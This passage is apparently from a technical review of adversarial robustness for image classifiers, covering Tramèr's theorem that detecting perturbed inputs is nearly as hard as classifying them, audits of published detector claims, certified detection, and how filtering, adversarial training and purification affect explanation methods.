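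Such copies don't always work well. Tramèr and colleagues report that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and that success depends on how closely the copy resembles the target. Carlini and Wagner reached 98% success on MNIST, but their limited-knowledge attacker knew the training method and had half of the training images. The average distance between the original and altered images was 5.1 without the detector and 5.3 with it, an increase of only 4%. An attacker with full access needed a distance of only about 2, so nearly all of the extra difficulty came from hiding the classifier. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) argues for testing defenses under these conditions, since a defense that fails against an attacker with full access may still be useful against a weaker one.

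A filter can also make an attack harder to hide. On MNIST, evading the dropout detector took changes that people could almost notice, and evading a detector based on the density of activations took changes that were beginning to be visible. A human reviewer might then catch what the filter misses.

The case for filtering is strongest when the disturbance is accidental, such as a faulty sensor or a blurred scan. Such faults don't adapt to the detector, so a detection rate measured on a representative sample should hold as long as the same kinds of fault keep occurring. Catching them could prevent many errors like those Mouton and colleagues found on degraded medical images.

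But accidents rarely produce adversarial perturbations, as the random changes in the linear example showed. The filter was also supposed to remove decisions that nobody could explain, and most accidental errors have a cause that people can name, such as blur.

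## Is detecting perturbed inputs easier than classifying them correctly?

Detecting perturbed inputs is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than it appears. Researchers have largely assumed that detection is easier. A hospital's filter, for example, has to notice only that something is wrong with a scan, while a robust classifier has to decide whether the scan shows a tumor despite the perturbation. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands every perturbation up to a distance ε can be converted into a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to ε/2, and vice versa. Both conversions may take far too long to run, however.

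### What the detector has to achieve

The theorem concerns the whole filtered system F, not the bare classifier f. The system is robust at distance ε on a clean input x with correct label y if

F(x) = y, and F(z) is either y or "rejected" for every z within ε of x

Robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean inputs for which this holds. Under the first condition, rejecting a clean input counts as an error, so a filter can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything. An ordinary classifier can't reject anything, so it must meet the stricter condition f(z) = y for every z within the budget.

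### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose that a system is robust at distance ε on some clean input x, and that an attacker moves x to a new input z, at most ε/2 away. Tramèr's classifier labels z as follows:

1. It runs the filtered system on z. If the system accepts z, the classifier outputs the system's label.
2. If the system rejects z, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and outputs the label of that input.
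3. If there is no such input, it guesses.

If the system accepts z, the label must be right, because z is within ε of x and the system never accepts and mislabels an input that close to x. If the system rejects z, the search will find an input the system accepts, because x is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x.

The search may find some other accepted input w instead of x. The triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, covers this case:

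distance from x to w ≤ distance from x to z + distance from z to w ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So w is also within ε of x, and its label must be right too. The classifier therefore labels z correctly without needing to identify the original image. This holds for every clean input on which the filtered system is robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the system's robust accuracy with detection at ε. The classifier is also at least as accurate on clean inputs, because it copies every label the system gives.

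### Two points on a line

Suppose inputs are single numbers and only two of them are clean, 0 (class A) and 5 (class B). The detector accepts inputs within 0.5 of either point and rejects the rest. It is robust at ε = 4, because an attacker who starts at 0 can get no higher than 4, and the detector accepts nothing below 4.5 as B. An attacker who starts at 5 can get no lower than 1, and the detector accepts nothing above 0.5 as A.

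The theorem implies that there is a classifier robust at distance 2. If the detector rejects an input at 2, the classifier searches the inputs within distance 2 of it, from 0 to 4. The only accepted inputs in that range are those from 0 to 0.5, which have the label A, so the classifier answers A. For an input at 3, it searches from 1 to 5, finds accepted inputs only from 4.5 upward, and answers B.

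For an input at 2.5, the search runs from 0.5 to 4.5 and finds one accepted input of each class. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this input, because it is more than 2 away from both clean points.

No classifier could be robust at distance 4 here, because an attacker could move either clean point to 2.5, and whichever label the classifier gives 2.5 will be wrong for one of them. Robust classification is possible only at distances below 2.5, and robust detection only at distances below 5. The factor of two in the theorem is thus a real advantage for detection that a better proof could not remove.

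Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send messages over unreliable lines. If the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111, four flipped bits can't turn one into the other, so the receiver can detect up to four errors. The receiver can correct up to two errors by picking the closest valid message. In this comparison, clean inputs correspond to valid messages, and the perturbation corresponds to the errors.

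### Turning a classifier into a detector

The reverse construction starts with a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The new system accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves a clean input x to z, up to ε away, and the system accepts z. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. It has the same label as z, because the system accepted z, and the same label as x, because the classifier is robust within ε/2 of x. So the label of z is correct.

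Tramèr states this result for any distance measure, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point always exists under the L2 and L-infinity distances, but it may not when distance is the number of changed pixels, since no image lies halfway between two that differ in a single pixel.

For the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, this filter is easy to build. Changing every pixel by 0.005 can shift the score by at most 0.5, so a filter meant to withstand changes of 0.01 rejects every picture with a score between −0.5 and +0.5. It accepts the clean cat picture, which scores +0.6, and rejects the perturbed one, which scores −0.4. For this picture, the best filter of this kind increases the change per pixel that the system can withstand from just under 0.006 to just under 0.012.

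The filter also rejects every clean picture that scores between −0.5 and +0.5, and with real networks there are many of these. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of clean photographs correctly, but withstands AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on only 75.28% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. A filter built from this classifier to withstand 16/255 would reject every clean photograph whose label an attacker could change within 8/255. It would therefore reject at least 18% of all clean photographs even though the classifier labels them correctly. In the earlier example of a million inputs, the filter would reject at least 180,000 clean ones, compared with about 50,000 at a false-positive rate of 5%.

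*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) derived a similar trade-off for problems with two classes. A classifier can become more robust only by doing worse on unperturbed data, whatever rule it uses to decide when to abstain.

### An audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than anyone has managed to build, then either its developers have made a breakthrough without noticing or the results are wrong. The check has three steps:

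1. Work out the robust accuracy with detection that the detector's results imply at its budget ε.
2. Halve the budget.
3. Compare the figure with the best robust accuracy that any classifier has reached at ε/2.

Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr estimated it from other figures. It must be at least

1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate − error rate on clean inputs

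One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, had a false-positive rate of 20%, a false-negative rate of at most 19% and an error rate of 5%. Subtracting all three from 100% leaves at least 56%. The three rates may count some inputs twice, so the true figure could be higher. Tramèr left out papers that reported only an AUC, which doesn't give these rates.

The audit covered 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier better than any then known. Those 12 include detectors by Lee et al., Miller et al. and Xu et al., and an early one by Hendrycks and Gimpel. One of the two exceptions, by Roth et al., adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change.

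| Detector | Images | Budget of the claim | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 1.45 | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 10/255 | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 0.5 | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | 76% | 5/255 | 30% |
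| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 4/255 | 79% |

If Miller and colleagues' detector really withstood every perturbation up to 2.9 on 75% of images, a slow but fully specified classifier would withstand every perturbation up to 1.45 on the same 75%. The best known classifier did so on only 30%. The gap was smaller in some of the 12 cases. For example, one ImageNet detector implied a robust accuracy of 7%, while the best classifier reached 5%.

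Most of these detectors had faced only fixed attacks, whereas the theorem concerns every perturbation within the budget.

An adaptive test can also be too weak. One detector of perturbed handwritten digits reportedly scored at least 74% against adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 8.9. According to Tramèr, that budget is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore usually replace a 3 with a genuine image of another digit, which a filter should accept.

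Tramèr doubts that robust classification is easy for a classifier with unlimited computing time, which someone who accepts the detection claims could conclude, but doesn't claim to have ruled it out. More data seem to help robust classifiers more than extra computing does. Adversarial training can already make a network withstand attacks on every CIFAR-10 training image, so the difficulty is withstanding attacks on new images. The classifier built from the detector uses its extra computing time only after training, to search for inputs the detector accepts, and needs no more training data than the detector did.

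Passing the audit doesn't show that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' claim was modest enough to pass, but an adaptive attack had already defeated their detector completely.

### The same claims against today's classifiers

Classifiers have improved since the audit, so some of the claims may no longer look extraordinary. Bunzel took the figures from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest model dates from 2024. The best robust accuracies on the leaderboard are 75.28% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 87.28% for CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5, and 62.12% for ImageNet at 4/255.

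The leaderboard's perturbation budgets differ from the halved ones in the audit, but a larger budget can only lower a classifier's robust accuracy. Lee and colleagues' claim implies a robust accuracy of 81% at 10/255, while no classifier on the leaderboard exceeds 75.28% even at 8/255. Hendrycks and Gimpel's claim implies 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, compared with the leaderboard's 62.12% at 4/255. The same reasoning applies to two more CIFAR-10 detectors, so at least four of the 12 claims still imply a classifier more robust than any on the leaderboard.

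The leaderboard has no figure close to Miller and colleagues' 1.45. *SDM* (2026) reports that an established attack succeeded 93.12% of the time at an L2 budget of 1.5 against one defended CIFAR-10 network. The same attack succeeded 36.86% of the time at 0.5, so that network is far from the best, and the result doesn't show how well a current leader would do at 1.5.

The check also works on new detectors. The verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained on adaptive attacks caught about 39% of such attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with a false-positive rate of about 5%. Even if the classifier made no mistakes on clean images, the formula would guarantee only about 34% robust accuracy with detection. The best classifier on the leaderboard is robust on 75.28% of images at the same budget without a detector. So the verifier's results are believable, but they give no reason to prefer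 a filter to a robust classifier.

### How much easier is detection?

The audit's figures give a rough idea of how much the factor of two matters. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr used for comparison had a robust accuracy of 85% at 2/255 and 79% at 4/255. The reverse construction would turn it into a filtered system that scores 85% at 4/255, a gain of six percentage points. The gain is bigger at larger budgets. The filtered system would score 59% at 20/255, whereas the classifier's robust accuracy had already fallen to 44% at 13/255.

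Detection is therefore easier than correct classification, but a filter that did much better than these figures would imply a better classifier.

### Certified detection

Audits of this kind would be unnecessary if developers could prove how robust their detectors are. A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within a budget changes a network's label for a given input. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes using a certifier in a running system, which abstains whenever it can't obtain this proof, or certificate. This is a practical version of the reverse construction. Suppose a clean input has a correct label and a certificate for ε/2. If the system accepts only inputs with a certificate for ε/2, it can't accept a wrong label for any input within ε of the clean one.

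A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input that an attacker could exploit, and complete if it certifies every other input. Complete certification is NP-complete for deep networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical certifiers are incomplete, so a filter that uses one rejects some clean inputs that no attacker could exploit.

Tramèr compared a certified classifier with a certified detector that another group had developed for CIFAR-10. The classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, which implies that a detector could reach 39% at 8/255. The actual detector reached 37% and was fast enough to use. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector.

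| Budget for detection | Implied by the certified classifier | Reached by the certified detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8/255 | 39% | 37% |
| 16/255 | 33% | 32% |

Tramèr takes the close match as evidence that, with current techniques, detectors can handle about twice the budget that classifiers can. The evidence covers only one pair of systems at two budgets. Unlimited computing time would clearly help with certification, since a program could check every input within the budget. A certified detector that beat the implied figure would therefore be less surprising than an uncertified one.

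Certified classification has improved since then. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) reports a certified accuracy of 71.8% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 62.9% for a method published in 2023. By the same reasoning, a filter based on the 2024 method would have a certified robust accuracy with detection of 71.8% at 4/255. Both methods classify many noisy copies of each input, so their guarantees are statistical. According to Mangal and colleagues, this is so slow that researchers typically test such methods on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images.

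### When computing time is limited

The search in Tramèr's first construction is usually infeasible, because even a small CIFAR-10 photograph has far too many altered copies within the budget to check one by one. A program could look for an accepted input by following gradients, as attacks do, but it isn't guaranteed to find one. Tramèr considers an efficient version of the construction implausible, at least with this approach.

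The theorem therefore leaves open whether a task with no fast robust classifier could have a fast detector. Other researchers have constructed artificial tasks for which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, assuming that certain kinds of encryption are secure. The theorem doesn't show that detectors for these tasks are also hard to learn, because a detector would imply only a slow robust classifier, which those results allow.

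*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies attackers and defenders with limited computing power, and includes an artificial task where both detection and classification can fail. Each ordinary input contains a bit, 0 or 1, followed by an encrypted copy of the same bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A classifier can learn to read the unencrypted bit, which always matches the label on ordinary inputs. An attacker encrypts one random bit and puts another random bit in front of it. A defender without the key can't tell whether the two match, so the classifier is wrong about half the time and a detector flags these inputs no more often than ordinary ones. With unlimited computing power, the defender could break the encryption, detect any mismatch and give the right label.

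Gluch and colleagues also prove a general result for classification tasks that a computer can learn with modest resources. For each such task, at least one of two things exists:

- a single attack that fools every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's computing resources, or
- a defense that holds against every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defender's.

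A defense succeeds if it labels most of the attacker's inputs correctly or flags them at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs. The defense in the proof may flag an input when two classifiers disagree about its label. This works because each input has only one correct label, so at least one classifier must be wrong.

Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply in this setting because the attacker may submit any input, including one that isn't slightly perturbed, and the defense has to flag a batch at an unusual rate rather than pick out the individual inputs that would fool the classifier. An unusual rate may reveal an attack without identifying which decisions to withhold, as with USAD, the test that compares batches of inputs.

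### Looking at the test inputs first

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses Tramèr's ideas to build a defense that can reject inputs and that chooses its classifier after receiving the full set of unlabeled, possibly perturbed test inputs. In theory, it can tolerate perturbations three times as large as a defense that receives the same test inputs but can't reject any, though it may fail to find a suitable classifier.

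The practical version by Palumbo and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result they cite, which used neither ability. This is within what the equivalence theorem allows. The classifier in Tramèr's audit reached 79% at 4/255, which already implies a slow detector with 79% at 8/255. Their method improves on that detector by running in a reasonable time. It needs the whole set of test inputs first, so a filter that has to judge each scan as it arrives couldn't use it in this form.

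### Patches, random directions and ordinary faults

The proof depends on the triangle inequality, so it doesn't apply to visible patches. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of neighboring pixels it covers. Suppose an attacker may place one small patch on an image. The constructed classifier would search for an accepted image by changing another patch, perhaps in the opposite corner. The image it finds could differ from the original in two separate places, which no single patch of the allowed size could produce. The detector's guarantee doesn't apply to such an image, and Tramèr leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for patches.

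Rejection can also help much more when the attacker has less control. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can move an image's activations in a late layer by any distance, but only in a random direction. A classifier that must label every point can't reliably resist this attack. With two or more classes, at least one class takes up no more than half of any large region, so a long enough step from a point in that class leads to a different label almost half the time.

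A classifier can do far better if it may abstain, giving a label only when the activations are close to those of a training example. If the classes are well separated in a space with many dimensions, a random line from one class will almost never pass close to an example of another. Tramèr's construction can't turn this detector into an equally good classifier, because the classifier would have to search back along the direction given to the attacker, which it doesn't have. Balcan and colleagues suggest that their model may describe changes in brightness, contrast or rotation, but an attacker who can choose every pixel isn't restricted to a given direction.

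Ordinary faults are even further from the theorem's assumptions, because nobody chooses them to fool the classifier. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, describes a result for simple classifiers in which robustness to random perturbations exceeds robustness to the worst-case ones by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of pixels. The linear example with 10,000 pixels has the same pattern. A filter that catches 95% of blurred or noisy scans therefore doesn't imply a breakthrough in robust classification, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt the figure. Bastounis and colleagues also warn that testing a system only with random perturbations isn't enough to show that it can withstand an attack.

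## Are the decisions that pass the filter easier to explain?

Filtering doesn't change the classifier, so even a perfect filter would leave the explanation of each accepted decision unchanged. Researchers have had some success improving explanations by controlling which inputs an explanation method tries, training a different network, or altering the input before classification. Each of these methods changes something that filtering does not.

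### Same classifier, same explanation

Suppose a filter catches every perturbed input and never flags a clean one. The claim that rejected inputs need no explanation then looks more plausible, because the filter no longer rejects thousands of ordinary inputs. The claim that "anomalous" is itself the explanation becomes true of every flagged input. The other objections to both claims remain.

A perfect filter supports claim C, that explanations of accepted inputs become more trustworthy, less than it supports the other claims. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all use only the classifier, so each produces the same explanation of an accepted input with or without the filter.

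The filter can still raise the average quality of the explanations people see by withholding bad ones. Suppose a method gives faithful explanations for 70% of clean inputs and for no perturbed ones. A perfect filter then raises the share of faithful explanations from 69.93% to 70% if one input in 1,000 is perturbed, and from 35% to 70% if half are.

If a perfect filter accepted an input, an investigator could also rule out tampering as the cause of a strange decision about it, but would still have to find the real cause.

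### Do unusual inputs have worse explanations?

A filter might also improve the average quality of explanations if the clean inputs it rejects tend to have bad ones. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea with two common reasons for a model to abstain, low confidence and novelty (the input lies far from the training examples). Neither is a test for adversarial perturbations, and the data were tables rather than images.

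Stradiotti and colleagues first used five sets of records, with SHAP as the explanation method. They counted an explanation as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible, and they simulated the judgments of plausibility. The AUC measures how well a criterion ranks good explanations above bad ones. For a model that predicts whether breast cancer patients need surgery, the AUC was 0.61 for novelty and 0.62 for confidence. For a model that tells sleep from waking, it was 0.54 for novelty and 0.24 for confidence, so the confident decisions tended to have the worse explanations. They note that a model can be both confident and accurate while relying on the wrong features.

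They then asked people to rate explanations of 1,050 predictions about whether a soccer shot would lead to a goal. Five people rated each explanation. Novelty had an AUC of 0.39 and confidence had an AUC of 0.46, so rejecting the most unusual shots would, if anything, have removed slightly more of the explanations people liked. A filter trained on such ratings reached 0.64. The ratings measure whether people agreed with an explanation, not whether it was faithful to the model.

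Detectors of adversarial perturbations might work better, but these results are evidence against assuming that unusual inputs tend to have bad explanations. The filter that worked best evaluated the explanations themselves. A system using it would withhold even correct decisions if people found the reasons for them unconvincing.

### Filtering the inputs that an explanation method tries

The case for filtering is stronger if the detector is used inside the explanation method. LIME, SHAP and similar methods test altered copies of the input, many of which look like nothing in the training data. The classifier may give such a copy a confident label for no good reason, and that label then affects the explanation. The detector could remove these copies or give them less weight.

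Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, give less weight to altered copies of an image that look unfamiliar. Their detector scores each copy from 0, for one as unfamiliar as a plain gray square, to 1, for one as familiar as the original photograph. They multiply the classifier's probability by this score. For example, if the classifier labels a nearly gray copy "dog" with a probability of 0.9 and the copy's familiarity score is 0.1, it counts as 0.09. They add the detector to LIME, RISE and Occlusion (which slides a gray patch across the image).

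The 39 participants in the user study preferred the new maps for all three methods when asked about accuracy, trust and understanding. But the study used only images whose old and new maps were visibly different, and participants judged which map seemed better, so it didn't measure what they had learned about the classifier.

The computed measures were less favorable. The deletion test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how fast the classifier's probability falls. The new maps did worse than the old ones in five of eight comparisons for RISE and Occlusion. Qiu and colleagues object that the deletion test relies on unrealistic images. They propose a version that weights the results with their detector, and the new maps did better in all eight comparisons on that version. This is weak evidence, because they use the same detector to help make the maps and to score them.

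The weighting can also change what a map describes. Occlusion normally scores a patch by how much covering it lowers the probability of the label. The new version uses

original probability − (probability with the patch covered × familiarity score)

Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 whether or not a patch is covered, but covering the patch lowers the familiarity score from 1 to 0.5. The old method gives the patch a score of 0, while the new one gives it 0.9 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.45, so the new map partly explains the detector.

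The detector did fix one clear fault in RISE, which produced almost the same map for about 7% of images, whatever they showed. On such images from one collection, the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object 53% of the time with RISE and 93% of the time with the new method. Training the detector for ImageNet took 144 hours on four graphics processors.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested faithfulness more directly. They built simple models that followed known rules, so they knew which features each one used. Some were built to behave differently whenever a query looked like one from LIME or SHAP, which hid their rule. Their filter compares the model's label for each altered copy with its labels for the most similar real records, and replaces copies whose labels don't fit with new ones.

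The table gives a faithfulness score based on how highly the explanation ranks the features the model really used. Higher scores are better. Where there were two versions of the deceptive model, the table shows the one with two decoy features.

| Data and method | Open model, no filter | Open model, filter | Deceptive model, no filter | Deceptive model, filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reoffending risk, LIME | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
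| Reoffending risk, SHAP | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| German credit, LIME | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| German credit, SHAP | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Crime rates, LIME | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Crime rates, SHAP | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

The filter made explanations of the deceptive models more faithful in every row. For the non-deceptive models, which are closer to the classifier in the original proposal, it made no difference in three rows, helped in two and hurt in one.

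These experiments show that a detector can sometimes improve an explanation method. But they don't support placing a detector in front of the classifier, because both detectors screened the explanation method's queries rather than the inputs that users submit. A detector that works well on those queries may work poorly on adversarial inputs. For example, Qiu and colleagues adapted a detector of unfamiliar images, and such detectors often miss adversarial examples.

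### Counterfactuals that people can see

The same idea works better for counterfactual explanations of image classifiers, where the usual search tends to end in an adversarial perturbation. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, prevent this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic images by removing noise. Their program looks for an image x′ that minimizes

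loss of f(D(x′)) for the desired label + λ × distance between x′ and x

Here D adds a little noise to the image and then removes it with the diffusion model, and λ sets how much a large change counts against x′. D removes faint patterns, so the search has to change something larger, such as the shape of a mouth. A second step restores parts of the image that changed unnecessarily. For example, the diffusion model sometimes altered a person's hair when the search was meant to alter the smile.

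The classifier stays the same, so it loses no accuracy. On pictures of faces and road scenes, the finished images received the desired label more than 99% of the time. On three pairs of ImageNet classes, the success rate ranged from 47% to 97%, depending on the pair and the distance measure. Each explanation takes about 500 steps of the diffusion model.

Jeanneret and colleagues also tested their findings in the real world. Many of the images that changed a label from "young" to "old" showed a frown, so they photographed someone before and after frowning, and the label changed. Other images suggested that the classifier mistook high cheekbones for a smile. It labeled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red makeup on the cheeks raised its confidence. Each test was a single demonstration, but a person can understand, use and check these explanations.

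These explanations are also incomplete, even when they are true. The diffusion model removes invisible patterns before the classifier sees them, so the search can't show that such a pattern would also have changed the label. If a network relies on both frowns and non-robust features, this method will show only the frowns.

Some methods also use a second classifier. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) uses an adversarially trained network to steer the search away from meaningless changes, so the result may partly reflect what that network has learned. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using an attribution method to choose which region to change, but its explanations then depend on that method finding the right region.

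### Mistakes that nobody planted

Natural adversarial images are ordinary photographs that people recognize easily but a classifier misclassifies with high confidence. No one has perturbed them, so a filter for adversarial perturbations isn't designed to catch them. When they pass the filter, the classifier's decisions about them are among the accepted decisions that most need explaining.

In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people anticipate such mistakes. They showed 160 participants photographs and asked which of two labels a ResNet-50 classifier had chosen. When the classifier was wrong, the options were its answer and the true label. One group received no explanation, one saw attribution maps, one saw example images from both classes, and one saw maps and examples.

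The regression that Folke and colleagues fitted to the answers implies the following rates of correct prediction for a typical participant and class:

| Photograph | No explanation | Maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural adversarial image, classifier wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Standard image, classifier wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Standard image, classifier right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

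Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label images as they would. With saliency maps, they correctly predicted its labels for natural adversarial images nearly twice as often, but still only about half the time. Folke and colleagues suggest that the maps helped by showing that the classifier relied on strange features.

Every type of explanation made people slightly worse at predicting the classifier's decisions when it was right. If all mistakes were of the standard kind, maps would lower people's overall success rate unless the classifier was wrong on more than about 14% of images. A hospital might still accept more doubts about correct decisions to catch more mistakes. But from these figures, explanations seem most useful when the classifier is wrong, and a filter that removes successful attacks leaves fewer mistakes for people to catch.

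Filtering could even make a classifier harder to understand. Folke and colleagues think that seeing adversarial images together with explanations may help people better understand how the classifier decides. Someone who saw only accepted, correctly classified photographs would have less reason to doubt that the classifier recognizes images the way they do.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

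A search of preprints from 2023 onward turned up no study that compared the faithfulness, stability or human understanding of explanations with and without a filter for adversarial perturbations. The work by Stradiotti and colleagues comes closest, but its filters were not designed to detect such perturbations.

An experiment could use one classifier, one explanation method and a mixture of clean photographs, natural adversarial images and images from an adaptive attack. One group of people would study explanations of all the decisions, and a second group would study explanations of only the decisions that passed the filter. A third group would study explanations of an equally large random selection of the decisions, to separate the effect of filtering from the effect of seeing fewer examples. Everyone would then predict the classifier's answers on the same new images, as in the study by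 Folke and colleagues. If the second group predicted more accurately than the third, filtering would have helped people understand the classifier. The experimenters should vary the share of perturbed images, because a benefit that appears when half the images are perturbed may disappear when only one in 1,000 is.

Researchers should also measure faithfulness and stability separately. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reports that some explanation methods were hard to manipulate but scored poorly on faithfulness tests. On accepted images, an unchanged explanation method will necessarily score the same with and without the filter, so a fourth group could receive explanations from a method with a built-in detector, to test whether moving the detector into the method helps.

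### Training a different network

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, including which patterns it relies on. In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) found that attacks on sufficiently robust networks can serve as explanations. Their main technique penalizes a network during training if small changes to the input greatly change its outputs, and they sometimes combined it with adversarial training.

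They then ran attacks that were allowed much larger changes than usual, typically about 19 of the 255 brightness steps. When they pushed a photograph of a sandwich toward "donut", the attack turned a wrinkle in the bun into a hole. Pushing it toward "horse" added legs. These changes let a person see what the network associates with each class. The same kind of attack on an ordinary chest X-ray network produced a faint pattern that bore little relation to the areas that LIME and another attribution method highlighted.

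This largely removes the puzzle of why a counterfactual search explains a loan decision but not an image classification. But the robust network was less accurate, classifying 68.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.2% for the standard network. More recent robust networks lose much less accuracy, and the best one in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% correctly.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* measured what adversarial training does to attribution maps. It first derives a bound for a network with a single layer, f(x) = H(w · x), where w is the list of weights and H is a smooth function. For plain gradients,

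change in the map ≤ (sharpest curvature of H) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

A linear classifier has zero curvature, so its map never changes. Training that reduces curvature or shrinks the weights should make maps steadier, although the bound doesn't apply directly to deep networks.

The experiments compared ordinary networks, adversarially trained ones, and adversarially trained ones that also blur the activations in an early layer. The table shows results for plain gradient maps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Concentration is higher when fewer pixels account for most of the map. Instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the logits, so lower is better.

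| Images and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Concentration | Instability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
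| ImageNette, adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them steadier under random image noise. But it also made them more likely to change even when the network's outputs barely changed. Blurring reduced this instability, though only slightly on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNette it lowered accuracy by another four percentage points. Participants in a 65-person study found maps from networks with blurring more sufficient and trustworthy. This is evidence that the maps are convincing, but people can also be convinced by maps that misrepresent how the network reached its decision.

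The benefit may also be limited to images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that adversarial training often makes image features easier for people to interpret, but can make explanations less faithful for other kinds of data. Retraining also produces a new network, and a clearer explanation of that network doesn't explain the old one's decisions. For example, a bank that retrains its classifier after a complaint still has to account for the decision that led to the complaint.

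### Altering the input

Purification tries to remove the perturbation from an input before the network classifies it. Unlike filtering, this gives everyone a decision, but it can be unclear which input an explanation describes. If P is the purifier and f is the classifier, the decision on a scan x is f(P(x)). An explanation method can explain how f classified the purified scan, or how the whole system classified the original.

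An explanation of the classifier's decision on the purified image can differ completely from an explanation of the whole system's decision. For example, a linear classifier might give weights of +0.01 and −0.01 to two neighboring pixels with brightness 0.8 and 0.2. The purifier replaces both values with their average, 0.5, so the first explanation assigns +0.005 to the first pixel and −0.005 to the second. But these contributions cancel whatever the original values were, so the second explanation assigns zero to both pixels. Both explanations are correct, but someone who laid the first over the original image would conclude that the system had used the difference in brightness between the pixels, which the purifier had erased.

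The purifier may also erase something important. In *NoiseCAM*, Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023) blurred a photograph of a space shuttle and an adversarial version of it to protect an image classifier from attack. The classifier mislabeled both, calling the blurred clean photograph a matchstick. This is only one example, but Tan and colleagues warn that blurring and similar treatments can lower accuracy in general. An explanation of the "matchstick" label would have to start with the blur, since the original photograph contains no matchstick.

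Diffusion models can produce sharper purified images, but every decision then requires several passes through another large network. The models can also add or change details, as they did with people's hair in experiments by Jeanneret and colleagues. A radiologist who receives an explanation of a purified scan needs to see the purified and original scans side by side, because the shadow the explanation highlights may not be in the patient's lung.
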